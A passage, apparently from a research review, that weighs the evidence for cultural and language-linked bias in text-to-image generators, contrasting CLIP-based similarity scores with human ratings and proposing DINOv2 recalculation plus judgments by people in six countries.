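| Concept coverage is poor in Arabic and Hindi | CLIP scores for English captions | No separate human ratings, but CLIP scores detect objects well |
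| Repeated editing makes pictures worse | Experts' ratings | The CLIP score missed the decline |

The language cue has the strongest confirmation, since human judgments and results from an encoder trained without captions both support it. The evidence for a Western default from plain prompts is less complete. People confirmed an American lean in DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, and workshop participants saw it in Gemini, but the only similarity figures for the five newer open generators come from CLIP. Researchers could use DINOv2 to recalculate those figures from the same pictures, then ask people in the six countries to compare a sample of the pictures with local photographs.
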